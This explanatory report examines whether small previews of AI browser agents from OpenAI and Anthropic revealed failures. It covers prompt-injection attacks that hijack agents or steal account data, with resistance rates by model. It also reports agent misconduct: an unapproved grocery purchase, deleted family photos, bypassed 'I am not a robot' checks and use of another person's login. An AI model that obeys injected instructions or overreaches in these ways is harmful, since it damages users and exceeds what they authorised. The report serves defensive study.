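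Limiting a preview to 1,000 users caps the number of people who can be harmed, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each of them. Someone who loses a mailbox to an attacker is harmed as much as they would be in a wider release.

### Which lessons reached later models

Anthropic uses a library of attacks to train later models, and monitoring of real use is one of the library's three sources. The company doesn't say how many attacks came from each source, so real use may have supplied many of them or almost none.

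The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. In May 2025, four months into the Operator preview, the company replaced the agent's model with one based on o3. OpenAI trained the new model against risks such as prompt injection using "the same datasets and techniques" as before, and left the injection monitor unchanged. On the 31 attack scenarios from before Operator's launch, susceptibility fell from 23% with the old model to 20% with the new one, a difference of about one scenario. There was little sign in this release that the preview had taught OpenAI much about attacks.

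OpenAI may have applied lessons about confirmations faster. When it prepared the API version of Operator's model in March, about a month after the egg purchase, its testers checked whether the model missed confirmations for sensitive tasks. OpenAI didn't say that the purchase had prompted this check, and it knew before Operator launched that confirmations sometimes failed.

ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, gives a better idea of what carried over. OpenAI said it had expanded on the controls from Operator's preview, and it tested how often all three models resisted injections in the visual browser:

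| Test of the model without other safeguards | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Refused to leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Refused to fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The test in the last row most closely resembles Rehberger's attack on Operator. ChatGPT agent did better on it than the original Operator but worse than the version it replaced. Users may not have been worse off, because OpenAI had other defences against such attacks, including monitors that it could update quickly. But the model itself had become less resistant to a kind of attack that the preview had made public months earlier.

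A company may also be able to find attacks without any users. The automated attacker that OpenAI used on Atlas found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. This weakens the case for using previews to discover attacks, since a simulator can try far more attacks than a few thousand users will encounter.

An automated attacker doesn't replace real use, because it can't show OpenAI what criminals are actually doing. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it observes among real attackers into the same system, which then searches for variations. An attacker built to hijack the agent also isn't designed to find mistakes the agent makes unaided, such as buying eggs when the user asked for a price.

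### Weak agents and the failures of stronger ones

Anthropic based its argument for releasing early on its AI Safety Levels, a scale that ties the safeguards a model needs to the danger it poses. Its first computer-using model needed only Level 2 safeguards. The company thought it would be riskier to introduce computer use with a model at Level 3 or 4, because such a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

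A small preview is a reasonable precaution only while models are too weak to do great harm through a few users. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lends this some support, warning that even a restricted release could be extremely dangerous if the model is capable enough and poorly aligned.

The objection is that a weak agent may not show the failures of a strong one. For example, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered browser tasks to make them harder and sorted 3,037 failed runs by cause. Six of its nine agents read web pages as text, while the other three worked only through the screen.

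Two of the three screen-only agents failed mostly at operating the interface, almost always by repeating the same action. Interface failures made up 72% of failures for the agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for the one running Claude Opus 4.7. Overreach, which roughly means doing the required work and then something more, accounted for less than 1% of the screen-only agents' failures but 18% of the text-based agents'. The screen-only agents rarely got far enough to overreach, so their lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were more restrained.

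A preview of such an agent would produce many reports of loops and almost none of overreach. Unsafe shortcuts, which the early previews rarely recorded, may have been underreported in the same way.

Some failures, however, carry over to later agents. Hidden instructions worked on the first beta and still worked on some much stronger agents in 2026, so the early warning was useful. Companies also had time to build confirmations and monitors while their agents were too clumsy to do much damage. But to catch failures that come with greater ability, a company would need to start again with a small release whenever an agent becomes much more capable, as OpenAI did with each size of GPT-2.

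Willison raised a different objection two days before Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot. He expected that the whole concept of a browser extension with an agent was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". If he was right, a preview could only delay the company's choice between an unsafe product and none at all. Attacks on Anthropic's agent have since succeeded much less often in the company's own tests, which counts against the strongest form of his view, but outsiders have continued to find attacks that work.

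Anthropic replied at the time, in part, that other companies were already releasing browser agents, so holding back its own would not have kept such products from the public.

### Who found each failure

The table gives the earliest well-documented case of each failure, though there may have been earlier ones that nobody published.

| Failure | First described | First shown in use | By whom | Change in response |
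|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread screens | October 2024, Anthropic's launch post | February 2025, Operator misses a minus sign | Journalist using the preview | OpenAI said it was working on the agent's "perception" |
| Loops | January 2025, OpenAI's tests of Operator | No well-documented preview case | Company testers | None known |
| Unapproved purchases | January 2025, OpenAI's system card | February 2025, the egg purchase | Journalist using the preview | OpenAI said it was making confirmations stricter |
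| Messages to the wrong person | January 2025, OpenAI's tests | No well-documented preview case | Company testers | Confirmations before sending, in place at launch |
| Unwanted deletions | January 2025, OpenAI's tests (email labels) | February 2026, Claude Cowork deletes family photos | User | None known |
| Hidden instructions that take over the computer | October 2024, Anthropic's launch post | October 2024, attacks on Anthropic's beta | Outside researchers | No specific fix known; better training and classifiers later |
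| Hidden instructions that steal data from the user's accounts | January 2025, OpenAI's system card, in general terms | Early 2025, attack on Operator | Outside researcher | The specific attack stopped working after about two weeks |
| Instructions in tab titles, web addresses and invisible form fields | August 2025, Anthropic's tests | No well-documented pilot case | Company testers | New safeguards before the pilot |
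| Injections that steer Atlas through many steps | December 2025, OpenAI's tests | No attack by criminals known at the time | OpenAI's automated attacker | A retrained model for all Atlas users |
| Ticking "I am not a robot" | January 2025, when OpenAI trained Operator to leave such checks to the user | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | User, after the full launch | None known |
| Using another person's login | February 2026, Anthropic's system card | Early 2026, inside Anthropic | Company staff | No specific fix known |

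Company testers first described most of these failures, and outsiders gave most of the public demonstrations. Few cases came from ordinary users who tried the agent and reported a problem, though the previews were nominally for them. Among the outsiders, Rehberger bought a month's subscription to Operator so he could attack it, and Fowler was reviewing it for a newspaper.

The previews may therefore have been most useful for giving outsiders access, in which case it matters who was allowed in. Anyone in the United States could try Operator for $200, but Anthropic chose the first 1,000 users of its Chrome extension from a waiting list. The security company Zenity reported its attack on the extension on 27 December 2025, nine days after Anthropic opened it to every paid plan. The timing could be a coincidence, but a pilot restricted to trusted users keeps out many of the people most likely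 to break the product.

### What pilot users reported

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a systematic account of what its preview users experienced. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available, it described its safeguards and the results of its attack tests. It didn't say how many problems users had reported during the year-long pilot and beta, what kinds they were, or whether anyone had encountered a real attack. OpenAI's system cards for o3 Operator and ChatGPT agent likewise report the company's own tests.

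A useful account would include the number of tasks, the failures of each kind and the near misses. The companies could collect some near misses automatically by recording when a user rejects a purchase or email the agent has proposed, since a rejection may mean the user caught a mistake before the agent acted. Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code, so it can count such decisions.

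Other industries treat near misses as a standard source of evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Fowler likewise told OpenAI about the purchase himself.

New laws won't fill the gap, because they cover much graver events than an unwanted grocery order. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents such as deaths, serious property damage and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks and events such as a loss of control that causes injury or death.

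Public databases record some smaller incidents but rarely include enough information to explain them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and a record of changes to the model and its software. For the egg purchase, Operator's written reasoning might show whether it believed Fowler had asked it to buy the eggs or knew he hadn't and bought them anyway. A misunderstanding would call for better interpretation of requests, while a knowing purchase would call for a stricter block on payments. OpenAI was in a good position to find out because it ran both the browser and the model.

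Companies have some good reasons not to publish such records, which can contain passwords, addresses and private messages, but privacy doesn't explain why they haven't published simple totals. Ezell and colleagues suggest that public reports leave out the sensitive parts and that companies give fuller records to investigators on request. They also note that developers have poor incentives to share findings that may embarrass them.

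A company could also ask its users directly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) presents participants with five types of agent failure and asks whether they have experienced each one, how they recovered, and how likely they are to delegate a similar task again. A survey like this would have been easy to give to 1,000 invited testers, and it could pick up failures that users noticed but didn't report.

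OpenAI and Anthropic still disclose more than most of their competitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of 25 of 30 prominent agents had published no internal safety results. The index leaves out limited pre-releases, so it doesn't cover the stage when developers say they learn the most.

Experts seem to value this kind of information more than staged release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Between 70% and 91% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Staged release of powerful models was on the list but not among the eight measures that stood out. The survey concerned large-scale dangers such as attacks on infrastructure, so it is only indirect evidence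 about shopping agents.

### Separating a preview's effect from better models

An agent that fails less often after a preview may have improved because of the preview, or simply because the company switched to a better model. Let *r*(old, before) be the failure rate of the old model before the company applies any lessons from the preview, and *r*(new, after) the rate of the new model with those lessons. The total improvement has two parts:

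*r*(old, before) − *r*(new, after) = [*r*(old, before) − *r*(new, before)] + [*r*(new, before) − *r*(new, after)].

The first bracket is the benefit of the new model, and the second is the benefit of the lessons. Separating them requires testing the new model without the lessons, and companies rarely publish such a test.

The November 2025 results from Anthropic come close, because they cover several models with both old and new safeguards. The attack success rate fell by 9.3 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and Claude Opus 4.5 with the new ones. The new safeguards account for 6.2 of those points if the model changes first and 8.7 if the safeguards change first, so in either case they explain more of the drop than the better model does.

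But Anthropic might have built the same improved safeguards without the preview, using attacks from its red teamers and automated systems. It could test this by removing every attack that came from monitoring real use, retraining its classifiers on the rest, and comparing the original and retrained versions on attacks that neither had seen. If they did equally well, the preview would have added little to this defence.

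An easier method is to record when each attack first appeared in each source. If red teamers found it in June and a user encountered it in September, the preview didn't reveal it. OpenAI must have made a similar comparison for its automated attacker and could do the same for reports from preview users.

Experiments with users would provide stronger evidence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* suggests randomised trials that compare organisations using a system in different ways, or not using it at all. An agent's maker could randomly give half its users a new confirmation rule and count how many unwanted purchases each half reports. Both groups would use the same model, so a better model couldn't explain any difference between them. For rare and serious failures, though, the maker would need a great many users, and it might be wrong to withhold a promising safeguard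 from half of them.

Without an experiment, timing is the best evidence. Rehberger's attack on Operator stopped working about two weeks after he began demonstrating it, well before OpenAI switched the agent's model to o3 in May 2025, so the new model can't have been the cause. By far the most likely explanation is that OpenAI responded to his report.

The egg purchase is harder to judge. OpenAI announced in February that it was improving confirmations but published no new results until May, by which time it had also changed the model. Confirmation recall had risen from 92% to 94%, a difference that could be chance in a test of 607 tasks. OpenAI had kept the older model in the API, so it could have tested that model with any new confirmation rules to show how much the rules helped on their own.
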